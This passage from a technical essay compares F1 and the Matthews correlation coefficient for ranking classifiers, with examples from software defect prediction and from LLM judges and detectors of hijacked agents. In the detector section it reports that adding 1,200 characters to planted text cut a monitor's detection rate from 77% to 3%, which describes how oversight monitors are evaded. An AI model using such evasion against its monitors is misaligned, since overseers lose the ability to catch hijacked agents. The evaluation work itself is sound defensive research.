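F1 is 6% lower than the geometric mean of precision and recall when one is twice the other, 20% lower when it is four times the other and 40% lower when it is nine times. B's recall is 2.8 times its precision, so its F1 is 12% lower than its geometric mean. B leads A by less than 8% in the geometric mean, so it falls behind in F1. When positives are rare and systems perform well above chance, reversals usually occur because a system with unequal precision and recall has a small lead in the geometric mean and loses it in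 the harmonic mean.

The lopsided system can also be the one with high precision and low recall. Lavazza and Morasca compare a classifier with 80% precision and 20% recall to one with 50% precision and 30% recall. The first has the higher geometric mean (0.400 against 0.387), but the second has the higher harmonic mean, which is F1 (0.375 against 0.320). On 1,000 events with 20 attacks, the first would find 4 attacks with 1 false alarm, and the second would find 6 attacks with 6 false alarms. Their MCCs would be 0.395 and 0.378. The MCC is higher here for the system that raises fewer alarms, whereas between A and B it was higher for the one that raised more.

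If precision equals recall, the harmonic and geometric means are the same. The system then answers "yes" exactly as often as positives occur, so q = π, and Lavazza and Morasca's relation shrinks to

MCC = (F1 − π) / (1 − π)

F1 and the MCC always rank systems of this kind in the same order, at any prevalence. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) says that in this situation the choice of measure "becomes academic". But both systems have to meet the condition, and only A does, so the two scores can still rank A and B differently.

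Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) point out in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* that F1, although a mean of precision and recall, sometimes ranks systems exactly as one of them does, regardless of the other. Gilbert's ratio from the tornado dispute, TP/(TP + FP + FN), always ranks systems in the same order as F1 and shows how this can happen. Its denominator is the number of positives plus the number of false alarms (FP). If every system raises far more false alarms than there are positives, the ratio is close to TP/FP, which ranks systems by precision. If false alarms are few compared with the positives, the denominator hardly varies and the ratio ranks systems by recall. On a test set with 20 attacks and hundreds of false alarms per system, F1 is therefore likely to favour precision, even though its formula treats precision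 and recall alike.

The scores also depend on how the negatives became so numerous. Crall's limit adds only negatives that the system correctly dismisses, so precision and recall don't change. This happens when an evaluator pads a test set with obviously harmless events. If the added events are as difficult as the old ones, false positives increase along with true negatives, and precision falls. The negatives added for systems A and B were of this more difficult kind, and both scores fell for both systems as prevalence decreased from 10%.

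### Positives in the majority

When positives are common, the means explain much less. Two more invented systems, C and D, judge 1,000 attacks of which 700 succeeded.

| System | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | Geometric mean | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 690 | 10 | 270 | 30 | 0.831 | 0.842 | 0.200 |
| D | 500 | 200 | 30 | 270 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.564 |

C answers "yes" to almost everything and recognises only 30 of the 300 failures. D recognises 270 of them but misses more of the successes. C has the higher F1, and it would still rank first if the geometric mean of precision and recall replaced the harmonic mean. D has the higher MCC because the MCC counts true negatives, which neither mean does. The two scores also disagree much more here than they did for A and B, whose MCCs were only 0.034 apart. If the evaluator made "the attack failed" the positive class, D would have the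 higher F1 as well, at 0.701 to C's 0.176.

Lavazza and Morasca worked out how far the MCC can vary for a given F1 and prevalence. The highest possible value is

√[F1 × (1 − π) / (2 − (1 + π) × F1)]

The lowest value depends on whether F1 reaches 2π/(1 + π), the score of a judge that always answers "yes". At or above that level, the MCC cannot be negative, and its minimum is

√[F1 × ((1 + π) × F1 − 2π) / (1 − π)]

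Below that level, the minimum is

−√[1 − F1 / (2π(1 − π) + π² × F1)]

They also derived how high a second system's F1 must be to guarantee that its MCC is higher than the first system's. The table applies these formulas to a system with an F1 of 0.80.

| Prevalence | Lowest possible MCC | Highest possible MCC | F1 with which a second system is certain to have the higher MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.796 | 0.814 | above 0.817 |
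| 50% | 0.566 | 0.707 | above 0.860 |
| 70% | −0.122 | 0.612 | above 0.897 |
| 85% | −0.199 | 0.480 | above 0.939 |

At a prevalence of 2%, an F1 of 0.80 almost determines the MCC, and a system that leads by 0.02 in F1 is guaranteed to have the higher MCC too. At 70%, the MCC for the same F1 can be fairly good or below zero, and the lead must be about 0.10 to guarantee the same order. Lower scores require a larger lead. At a prevalence of 2%, A's F1 of 0.500 is not enough to guarantee a higher MCC than B, whose F1 is 0.474. A would have needed an F1 of at least 0.562.

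Real classifiers show the same pattern. Lavazza and Morasca built 837 classifiers on 70 sets of program code, in which the share of faulty modules ranged from 0.7% to 98.8%. The two scores carried practically the same information when this share was near 5%, but when it was about 75%, one classifier had an F1 of 0.77 and an MCC of only 0.23.

They also recalculated the results of a 2012 study by Li and colleagues that used F1 to compare four methods of finding faulty code on six datasets. CoForest had the highest F1 on five of the six, and the 2012 paper declared it the best. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, had the highest MCC on all six. Faulty code was not rare in any of the datasets, making up between 25% and 63% of the modules. On three of them, CoForest's F1 was lower than a judge would get by calling every module faulty. On the Lucene dataset, for example, CoForest scored 0.69, compared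 with 0.75 for calling every module faulty.

Comparing F1 between datasets is even riskier. In another study that Lavazza and Morasca re-examined, a method had an F1 of 0.672 on the Log4J project, where 96% of the modules were faulty, and 0.638 on Xerces, where 15% were. Given these figures, its MCC must be between −0.19 and 0.20 on Log4J and between 0.57 and 0.61 on Xerces, so its MCC was lower on Log4J even though its F1 was higher there.

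### Systems near chance

A system that guesses has an MCC of about 0 however often it answers "yes", but its F1 rises with the share of "yes" answers. *The MCC-F1 curve* (Cao, Chicco and Hoffman, 2020) shows this for classifiers that give each case a numerical score and answer "yes" above a threshold. As the threshold becomes more lenient, a guessing classifier's F1 rises from nearly 0 to nearly 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of cases whose correct answer is "yes".

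The MCC has a property that F1 lacks, which Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) call a "constant baseline" in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*. A score has this property if random answers get the same score on average, however many of them are "yes".

F1 can therefore rank weak systems by little more than how readily they answer "yes". In *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020), Yao and Shepperd give an example with 20 cases, half of them positive. One classifier answers "yes" 10 times and is right in 5 of them, which is exactly chance, so its F1 is 0.50 and its MCC is 0. Another answers "yes" 13 times and is right in 6 of them, which is worse than chance, but its F1 rises to 0.52 while its MCC falls to about −0.1. In the same way, a prompt that makes a language model answer "yes" more often could raise its F1 without making it better at telling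 attacks from harmless events.

The geometric mean of precision and recall approximates the MCC poorly when a system performs near chance, even if positives are rare. With 2% positives, a judge that answers "yes" to nearly everything has a precision of about 2% and a recall of nearly 100%, so the geometric mean is about 0.14 but the MCC is about 0. The approximation works only when prevalence is small compared with precision, and here both are about 2%.

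### How often published rankings changed

The best counts of how often the two scores rank a pair of systems in opposite orders come from studies of software defect prediction, in which researchers train classifiers to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Most of these studies predate the use of language models as security judges, but many compare several classifiers on the same data and report both scores.

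In their 2020 review, Yao and Shepperd found eight studies with 4,017 paired comparisons, each of two classifiers on one dataset. In 23% of the pairs, one classifier had the higher F1 and the other had the higher MCC. Their wider 2021 review, *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, covers 38 studies and 12,471 pairs. The two scores ranked the classifiers differently in 2,737 of those pairs, or 21.95%.

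Reversals were more common when the two F1 scores were close. The 2021 review sorted the pairs into three groups by the size of the F1 gap. The shares below are recomputed from its counts.

| F1 gap between the two classifiers | Pairs | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third (below 0.031) | 4,080 | 1,364 | 33% |
| Middle third | 4,438 | 943 | 21% |
| Largest third | 3,953 | 430 | 11% |

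A small F1 difference points in the wrong direction about one third of the time. Yao and Shepperd overstate this result when they write that it is as likely as not to do so, because they read the odds of reversal, 1,364 to 2,716 or about 0.5, as a probability. Only 426 of the 2,737 reversals involved an F1 gap below 0.01, so most were not trivial ties.

The 2020 review also found only a weak link between class imbalance and reversals. Over 112 datasets, the rank correlation between the share of faulty components and the share of reversals was 0.24. Yao and Shepperd were surprised by its direction, since datasets closer to an even split had more reversals. Lavazza and Morasca's formulas explain why. Faulty components were a minority in most of the datasets, with a median share of about 13.5%, so datasets closer to an even split usually had a higher prevalence, which lets the MCC vary more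 for a given F1. "Imbalance" is too vague to predict disagreement because it covers both 2% and 98% positives, which have opposite effects. One of the review's most extreme cases was a dataset with more than 95% faulty components, on which classifiers had nearly perfect F1 scores and MCCs around zero.

The 22% disagreement rate is specific to this sample of studies. One study supplied 1,890 of the pairs and another only 6, many studies reused the same datasets, and the rate depends on how similar the compared classifiers were. Yao and Shepperd treat every reversal as an error by F1, but the rate does not show which score was right.

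*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives an even less direct estimate, based on a theoretical grid of 9,261 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The rank correlation between F1 and each of the other scores it calculated, including the MCC, was only 0.64 to 0.69. But the grid mixes different prevalences, and F1 rises with prevalence, so part of the disagreement comes from comparing systems across test sets, which an evaluator with a single test set does not do.

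After the reviews, researchers in the same field still used F1 more often than the MCC. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction*, sampled papers from 2019 to 2023. Of the 97 that tested classifiers, 61 used F1 and 17 used the MCC.

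## The case for MCC and the replies

Chicco and Jurman recommend that every scientific field score yes-or-no classifiers with the MCC instead of F1 or accuracy. The advice has spread. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, repeats their claim that the MCC is more informative and truthful than F1. Their argument comes down to four requirements for a single score:

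- It uses all four counts of the confusion matrix.
- It gives guessing the same value on every test set.
- It does not depend on which class the evaluator calls positive.
- It is high only if precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value are all high. Specificity is 1 − FPR, and negative predictive value is the share of "no" answers that are right, TN/(TN+FN).

The MCC meets all four requirements and F1 meets none. Whether this makes the MCC the better choice depends on how much each requirement matters for the task.

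### Case A1

Chicco and Jurman's main example, which they call A1, is an invented test on 91 sick and 9 healthy people. The classifier recognises 90 of the sick people and none of the healthy ones. (Their text credits it with one healthy person, but their counts have none.)

| Positive class | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Healthy | 0 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0 | −0.03 |

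With "sick" as the positive class, F1 is 180/190 = 0.95. The MCC is (90 × 0 − 9 × 1)/√(99 × 91 × 9 × 1) = −9/285 = −0.03. The classifier looks excellent by F1 even though its answers have almost no correlation with who is sick. Swapping which class is positive lowers F1 to 0 and leaves the MCC unchanged.

Positives make up 91% of this case, so it does not show that F1 fails when positives are rare. A judge that calls everyone sick would have an F1 of 182/191 = 0.953, which is higher than the classifier's 0.947. A reader who knew the prevalence could therefore tell from F1 alone that the classifier was useless, which makes the case look less damaging to F1.

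The same is true of the only other case, among the six Chicco and Jurman invented, in which they find F1 misleading. It has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the classifier's F1 is 0.662, while always answering "yes" would score 0.667. Positives are rare in two of the six cases, at 10% and 11%. F1 is 0.17 and 0.29 there, and Chicco and Jurman agree that it is correctly low for these poor classifiers. Case A1 is therefore a warning about test sets such as the AgentDojo runs, where 85% of the cases were positive, and has little bearing on live alerts.

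Chicco and Jurman also compared five classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. The method with the highest F1 (0.87) found 92% of the cancers and correctly identified 52% of the healthy people. The method with the highest MCC (0.55) found 85% of the cancers and correctly identified 69% of the healthy people. Chicco and Jurman consider the first method's weakness on healthy people a flaw that F1 hides. But the first method missed about half as many cancers as the second, so a clinic might reasonably prefer it.

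Their stronger example is the method that came last. Its F1 of 0.75 looks respectable even though calling everyone a cancer patient would score higher, at about 0.78. Each test set held only about 12 people, so even averages over ten repetitions are rough.

### What a high MCC guarantees

The requirement that all four rates be high can be tested with algebra. Yule's product formula for the squared MCC can be written as

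MCC² = (recall + specificity − 1) × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so when the MCC is positive, each is at least MCC². Specificity cannot exceed 1 either, so recall is also at least MCC², and the same reasoning applies to the other three rates. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that all four rates are at least 81%.

The guarantee weakens quickly at lower scores, to only 49% at an MCC of 0.7. A system that finds 10 of 20 attacks among 1,000 events and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.70. Chicco and Jurman write that a high MCC requires a classifier to be right about most positives and most negatives, but this is certain only above about 0.71.

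F1 gives a similar guarantee for precision and recall, which must both be at least F1/(2 − F1), or about 82% for an F1 of 0.9. It guarantees nothing about specificity or negative predictive value unless the prevalence is known. If 2% of cases are positive, an F1 of 0.9 means both are above 99%, because the errors are few compared with the number of negatives. The MCC's extra guarantee is therefore valuable when positives are common but almost redundant when they are rare.

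### A fixed value for guessing

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random answers on test sets ranging from 1% to 99% positives, with 100 runs at each ratio. The average F1 rose to about 0.70 as the share of positives grew, while the average MCC stayed at its chance value. This gives MCC a practical advantage, because a reader can tell from it whether a system beats guessing without knowing the share of positives.

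Random answers have an MCC of 0 only on average, however. On a test set of N cases, their MCC has a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1). For 35 alerts this is 0.17, so an MCC of 0.2 would be weak evidence that a system does better than chance.

MCC also depends on correct labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows with simulated data that a classifier no better than chance can get a fairly high MCC if the reference labels contain errors. This happens only when the classifier's mistakes match the errors in the labels. If the two are unrelated, a guessing classifier still averages an MCC of 0. Shared mistakes are a real possibility when one language model supplies the labels and a similar one is being scored, and they inflate F1 as well.

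### Other scores meet the same requirements

Gösgens and colleagues checked a list of scores against formal versions of such requirements. F1 failed to meet the requirements that a score treat both classes alike and give guessing a fixed value. It also failed a requirement they call strong monotonicity, that every additional correct answer must raise the score, because an extra true negative leaves F1 unchanged. The MCC met all three requirements for yes-or-no questions.

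Gösgens and colleagues describe a family of scores that have every property on their list except behaving like a distance. They prove that no score can behave like a distance and also have a fixed chance value and ordinary monotonicity. The family includes the MCC and symmetric balanced accuracy, which for two classes is the plain average of recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value. The requirements therefore rule out F1, but the MCC is not the only score left.

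Scores that meet the same requirements can still rank models differently. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a rain forecast that differed only in the probability threshold for predicting rain. The MCC and symmetric balanced accuracy ranked two versions differently in 11.4% of comparisons, while the MCC and F1 did so in only 3.4%.

### Powers's objections to F1

The computer scientist David Powers criticises F1 at greater length in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. Several of his objections overlap with Chicco and Jurman's, namely that F1 measures performance on only one class, ignores true negatives and favours the majority class.

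Powers illustrates the last problem with programs that label parts of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%. A program that always answers "noun", whatever the sentence, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, so its F1 is 0.95. Powers found that developers commonly raised their F-scores by making programs guess this way. Weighting precision and recall differently does not help, because every weighted mean of 90% and 100% lies between the two. The MCC of such a program is 0. As in case A1, the positive class is the common one, and F1 would also be 0 if "verb" were the positive class.

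His other objections matter less when the goal is to rank systems. One is that 1 − F1 is not a proper distance, because the distance from A to C can be greater than the distances from A to B and from B to C combined. This could cause problems for a program that groups similar items, but it does not affect which judge scores higher, and according to Gösgens and colleagues, 1 − MCC has the same defect.

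Powers also objects that F1 divides the true positives by the average of two numbers, the count of real positives and the count of "yes" answers, so the result is not a share of any real group of cases. He warns against averaging F1 over classes or runs for the same reason. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, agree that F1 is not the probability of anything, but point out that F1/(2 − F1), which is Gilbert's ratio from the tornado dispute, is easier to interpret. For the model with 16 true positives, 24 false positives and 4 false negatives, this ratio is 16/44. There were 44 cases that were successful attacks or that the model labelled as such, and the model was right about 16 of them, or 36%.

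Powers recommends "informedness" rather than the MCC when the correct answers are known. Informedness is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. He would use the MCC mainly to compare two sets of labels, neither of which is the standard. He concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class, as in document search, but denies that it is ever the best choice.

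### When negatives are hard to count

On a fixed test set, F1 indirectly reflects true negatives, despite the objection that it ignores them. Every system faces the same number of negatives, so each additional false positive means one fewer true negative and a lower F1. F1 does not measure false positives as a share of all negatives, but that share is useful only if the number of negatives is meaningful.

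Hand and colleagues therefore say that using all four counts suits some problems and not others, and that the same is true of treating both classes alike. The two classes matter equally when a program distinguishes a spoken "yes" from a spoken "no", but the purpose of fraud detection is to find the fraudulent cases.

Many security agents produce a list rather than a series of yes-or-no answers. Suppose an agent reads a log to find an attacker's network addresses. It lists 10, of which 8 are correct, and misses 2 of the attacker's addresses. There are 8 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, so F1 is 0.80. The number of true negatives depends on which addresses the evaluator thinks the agent considered.

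| Addresses counted as cases | Total | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that appear in an alert | 15 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All addresses in the log | 1,000 | 988 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agent's list is the same in both rows, but the evaluator's choice doubles the MCC. If the evaluator counted log lines or time windows instead, the number of negatives would depend on how finely the log was divided. A supporter of the MCC could use the geometric mean of precision and recall, which the MCC approaches as the number of true negatives grows. Like F1, however, that measure leaves out true negatives, so the supporter would have to give up the requirement to use all four counts.

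### Easy negatives can raise the MCC

Even when the negatives can be counted, an evaluator can raise the MCC by adding cases that nobody would get wrong. Suppose a system has 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 40 true negatives. Its F1 is 0.80 and its MCC is (1,600 − 100)/2,500 = 0.60. If the evaluator adds 900 harmless events and the system dismisses them all, F1 stays at 0.80 but the MCC rises to 37,500/47,500 = 0.79.

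In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) varied the number of true negatives while holding true positives at 90 and false negatives and false positives at 10 each. F1 stayed at 0.90. Adding true negatives with the other counts fixed raises MCC, and most of the gain comes from the first additions.

| True negatives | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
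| MCC | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

There is a good argument that the MCC should rise if the added events could have fooled the system. In the example with 900 added events, the prevalence drops from 50% to 5%. A precision of 80% is a much greater achievement when a random "yes" would be right 5% of the time than when it would be right half the time. But if the new events are empty log entries that could not have fooled the system, it has shown no additional skill.

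Easy negatives can also change which system has the higher MCC. Systems C and D judged 1,000 attacks, of which 700 had succeeded. C answered "yes" to almost everything and had an MCC of 0.20, while D had 0.56. If the evaluator adds 10,000 harmless events that both systems dismiss, C's MCC rises to 0.83 and D's to 0.81. F1 ranks C first with or without the added events.

Whether the new ranking is reasonable depends on what the system will be used for. C's 270 false positives are 90% of the original negatives but under 3% of the enlarged set. The 10,000 added events belong in the test if the system will have to sort through ordinary traffic. If it will only be given attempted attacks, including those events hides C's inability to recognise failed attacks.

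### Scores from different test sets

The MCC also changes with prevalence, as systems A and B showed. Baygin and colleagues calculated the scores of a system that always finds 80% of positives and dismisses 90% of negatives.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.704 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.074 |

The fall in the MCC is justified, since more than 99% of the alarms are false at the lower prevalence. But equally capable systems may have an MCC of 0.70 on one test set and 0.07 on another. An MCC of zero means chance performance on any test set, but values above zero are not comparable between test sets when prevalence differs.

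The error can also go the other way. *Mind your prevalence!* gives an invented example of a model tested on two sets, one with 60% positives and the other with 90%. The model's recall and specificity were both lower on the second set, yet its MCC was higher.

The remedy proposed there is a balanced MCC, which is the value the MCC would have if half the cases were positive. In terms of the true and false positive rates it is

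balanced MCC = (TPR − FPR) / √[(TPR + FPR)(2 − TPR − FPR)]

The model with 16 true positives and 24 false positives has an MCC of 0.55 and a balanced MCC of 0.79. The balanced score allows a fairer comparison with systems tested elsewhere, but it no longer reflects that 60% of this model's alarms were false.

Both scores can also favour systems that miss most of a rare class. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping groups and chose the decision threshold that maximised each score. At the threshold with the highest MCC, the share of positive cases detected fell from 77% when 30% of cases were positive to 32% when 1% were. The share fell from 87% to 43% for a version of F1 weighted towards recall, and from 61% to 18% for one weighted towards precision.

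Holzmann and Klar also object to comparing scores on ready-made confusion matrices, as Chicco and Jurman did with their six cases. Developers use a score to choose thresholds and models, so the score affects which confusion matrix they get. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues for replacing the MCC with expected cost, which gives each kind of error its own weight.

### When each score is the better summary

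The MCC is the better summary when both answers matter, the negatives are well-defined cases and the reader needs to know whether the system beats guessing. The question Fumero and colleagues put to their agent meets these conditions. Each recorded incident is one case, a failed attack is as definite an outcome as a successful one, and a high F1 is easy to get because 70% of the attacks succeeded.

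Judges that measure an attack success rate are another example, since counting failures as successes distorts the rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), on choosing language models as judges, warns that a judge can do badly on negatives and still have a high F1. It recommends balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which ranks systems in the same order as Powers's informedness. Balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence, so it can stay high when precision is poor. In Baygin and colleagues' example, it is 0.85 at both prevalences, even though precision falls from 89% to under 1%.

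F1 is the better summary when only the list of positives matters, or when the number of negatives is unknown. An analyst who receives a list of suspected attacker addresses wants to know how many are wrong and how many are missing, but has no use for the number of harmless addresses left off. F1 is also safer than the MCC if the evaluator has padded the test set with trivial negatives.

Anyone who reports F1 should publish the prevalence with it. Lavazza and Morasca advise against using F1 by itself, and ask researchers always to state the share of positives so that readers can at least check whether a classifier beats random answers. If precision and recall are published too, readers can calculate the MCC themselves. Substituting them into the earlier formula gives

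MCC = (precision − π) × √[recall / ((1 − π)(precision − π × recall))]

For the model with 40% precision, 80% recall and 2% prevalence, the formula gives 0.38 × √[0.8/(0.98 × 0.384)] = 0.554, the same value as the four counts give. The first factor is precision minus prevalence, so the MCC is positive only if precision is higher than prevalence.

Researchers often don't publish enough information to do this calculation. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined the results recorded for 2,298 benchmark datasets. About 13% of the datasets had results in F1 or a related F-measure, and 61% of those had no other kind of score.

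## Base rates and the cost of errors

Evaluators calculate F1 and the MCC from the cases in a test set. Those cases don't show how rare positives will be when the judge is in use, or how much more harm a missed attack does than a false alarm. Both affect whether the judge is worth using.

### Precision at the prevalence in use

A judge's precision on a test set holds only at that set's prevalence. If its true and false positive rates stay the same, its precision at any other prevalence π is

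precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The ratio of true to false alarms is easier to work out by hand:

TP/FP = [π/(1 − π)] × (TPR/FPR)

At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 negatives for every positive, so half of a judge's alarms are correct only if its TPR is 49 times its FPR. A judge that finds 80% of attacks would need an FPR of about 1.6%. Yang and colleagues tied 0.01% of live alerts to a successful attack. At that prevalence, even a judge that found every attack would need an FPR of 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct.

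Abbasi and colleagues applied the formula to detectors of hijacked agents. None of the evaluations they had audited varied the share of attacks. Their own tests used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. They set most alarm thresholds so that a detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that used counts of the tools the agent had called and ten other features, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' output.

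This detector had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1, at any prevalence. But at its threshold, this detector flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions, so its precision would be only 0.076 if 2% of sessions were attacked. Analysts would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

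The table adds two other detectors. One is a recurrent network that reads the tool calls in order. The other is AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, whether each action serves the user's request. Half of the test sessions were attacks. The F1 and MCC columns are recomputed from the published rates.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | F1 on test set | MCC on test set | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% | MCC at 2% |
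|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent network | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.238 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| AlignmentCheck | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.073 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

AlignmentCheck has the highest F1 on the test set but the lowest when attacks make up 2% of cases, where the recurrent network's F1 is more than twice as high. The network has the highest MCC in both settings, though MCC rankings can also change with prevalence, as they did for systems A and B.

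Precision depends on the kind of negatives as well as their number. Of the harmless test sessions, 27% were hard negatives, meaning they were difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of the ordinary sessions. With 2% attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if every negative were ordinary and 0.039 if every negative were hard. It would also be 0.039 with the actual mix of negatives and 1% attacks. AlignmentCheck, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, varied even more. It flagged 3.8% of the attack-free sessions in the AgentDojo benchmark and 31.3% of the harmless ones in AgentDrift. At 2% attacks, its precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

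The formula applies only when the same kinds of sessions are mixed in different proportions, and new conditions can change the TPR and FPR. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names to simulate unfamiliar tools, the logistic regression detector's FPR rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. At that rate, if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be at most about 3%, even if it found every attack. Attackers can also lower the TPR. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the same detector's TPR from 77% to 3%.

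### Expected cost

Expected cost, which Luciana Ferrer prefers to F1 and the MCC in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, is the average harm that a judge's errors do per case. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs r units, then

expected cost = r × π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR

On a fixed test set, this amounts to comparing r × FN + FP, which counts each miss as r false alarms. System A missed 10 of 20 attacks and raised 10 false alarms, for a total of 10r + 10. System B missed 2 and raised 38, for a total of 2r + 38. B's total is lower exactly when 8r > 28, or r > 3.5. A has the higher F1 and B has the higher MCC, so either metric can give the right ranking, depending on r.

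The comparison should also include judges that always give the same answer. Over the 1,000 events, always answering "no" costs 20r, because it misses all 20 positives at a cost of r each. Always answering "yes" costs 980, because it raises 980 false alarms at a cost of 1 each.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest judge |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always "no" |
| 1 to 3.5 | A |
| 3.5 to 471 | B |
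| Above 471 | Always "yes" |

If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check a false alarm, 3.5 false alarms take less than an hour, and an unnoticed successful attack will usually cost more than an hour of the analyst's time. At the other extreme, 471 false alarms take about 118 hours. If a miss costs more than that much work, the analyst should examine every event. The calculation assumes that every false alarm costs the same, which may not be true once analysts have more alerts than they can read.

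The break-even point between A and B depends on prevalence. If their error rates stay the same and 0.5% of events are attacks, B is the better choice when one miss is as bad as more than 14 false alarms. When 10% of events are attacks, that threshold falls to 0.64 false alarms. At 0.5%, F1 and the MCC both ranked A first, which is the wrong order for a security team that would accept 20 false alarms to catch one more attack.

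Ferrer also divides the expected cost by that of whichever constant answer has the lower expected cost. A normalised cost above 1 means that the judge does worse than always giving that answer. With r = 10, A has a normalised cost of 0.55 and B has 0.29. With r = 1, the figures are 1.0 and 2.0, so neither system would be worth running. An evaluator can use the prevalence expected in practice instead of the test set's. Prevalence and r affect the normalised cost only through r × π/(1 − π), so making positives rarer has the same effect as lowering the cost of a miss.

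The weakness of expected cost is that someone has to choose r. Evaluators who cannot agree on a value can still report the range of r over which each system has the lowest expected cost, as in the table above.

### The costs inside the MCC and F1

The MCC already contains one particular normalised cost. Suppose a miss costs (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is 49 at a prevalence of 2%. Missing every positive then costs as much as raising a false alarm on every negative, and the normalised cost is simply the miss rate plus the false positive rate, (1 − TPR) + FPR. One minus this cost is TPR − FPR, which is also the first factor of the MCC. With q again the share of "yes" answers, Ferrer therefore gets

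MCC = (1 − normalised cost) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

Ferrer objects to the second factor, arguing that giving one answer more often is neither good nor bad in itself. When two systems have the same normalised cost, and it is below 1, the MCC is higher for the one with more lopsided answers, meaning that q is further from one half. In Ferrer's example with 500 positives and 500 negatives, one system misses 125 positives and raises 125 false alarms, while another misses 250 positives and raises none. Both have a normalised cost of 0.5, but the first has an MCC of 0.50 and the second 0.58. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, a system that finds 10 positives and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.30, while one that finds all 100 and raises 810 false alarms has an MCC of 0.10. Both have a normalised cost of 0.9.

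Yule's product formula offers a partial reply to Ferrer's objection. Its second factor is the share of positives among cases answered "yes" minus the share among cases answered "no". In the balanced example, this gap is 50 points for the first system and 67 for the second, because every "yes" from the second system is right. The second system gets extra credit because its answers tell the reader more. That helps someone judge how far to trust a given answer, but it doesn't change the cost of the errors, so Ferrer's objection holds for choosing between systems when those costs are known.

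F1 contains a cost as well, and it changes with the score. If one system has an F1 of F, a second system scores higher exactly when

(2 − F)/F × extra true positives > extra false positives

System A has an F1 of 0.5, and at that score each extra attack found offsets three extra false alarms. System B finds 8 more attacks than A, enough to offset 24 false alarms, but it raises 28 more false alarms than A, so its F1 is lower. At an F1 of 0.9, an extra attack found offsets only 1.2 false alarms, and at 0.1 it offsets 19. The weight F1 gives to catching an attack therefore depends on how well the systems perform, not on how much damage an attack does.

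### Choosing a threshold when positives are rare

These built-in costs matter most when developers use a score to set the threshold for answering "yes". Holzmann and Klar express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence in a case would be if the case were positive than if it were negative. They prove that for any score that rises with both the true positive rate and the true negative rate, the best classifier answers "yes" above some likelihood ratio δ, as long as it makes some errors of each kind without getting a whole class wrong. The value of δ is the gain in the score from a small rise in the true negative rate, divided by the gain from an equal rise in the true positive rate. For F1 this gives

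δ = [(1 − π)/π] × F1/(2 − F1)

where F1 is the highest value the classifier can reach.

Holzmann and Klar worked out how δ changes as positives become rarer in several examples, since the theorem alone does not determine this. In the simplest example, the evidence follows a bell curve in each class, and the averages are two standard deviations apart. The last column, recomputed from their thresholds, gives the cost of a miss at which the F1 threshold would also minimise expected cost.

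| Prevalence | Best δ for F1 | Positives found | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 62% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 19 | 32% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 13% | 14 |
| 0.01% | 215 | 5% | 47 |

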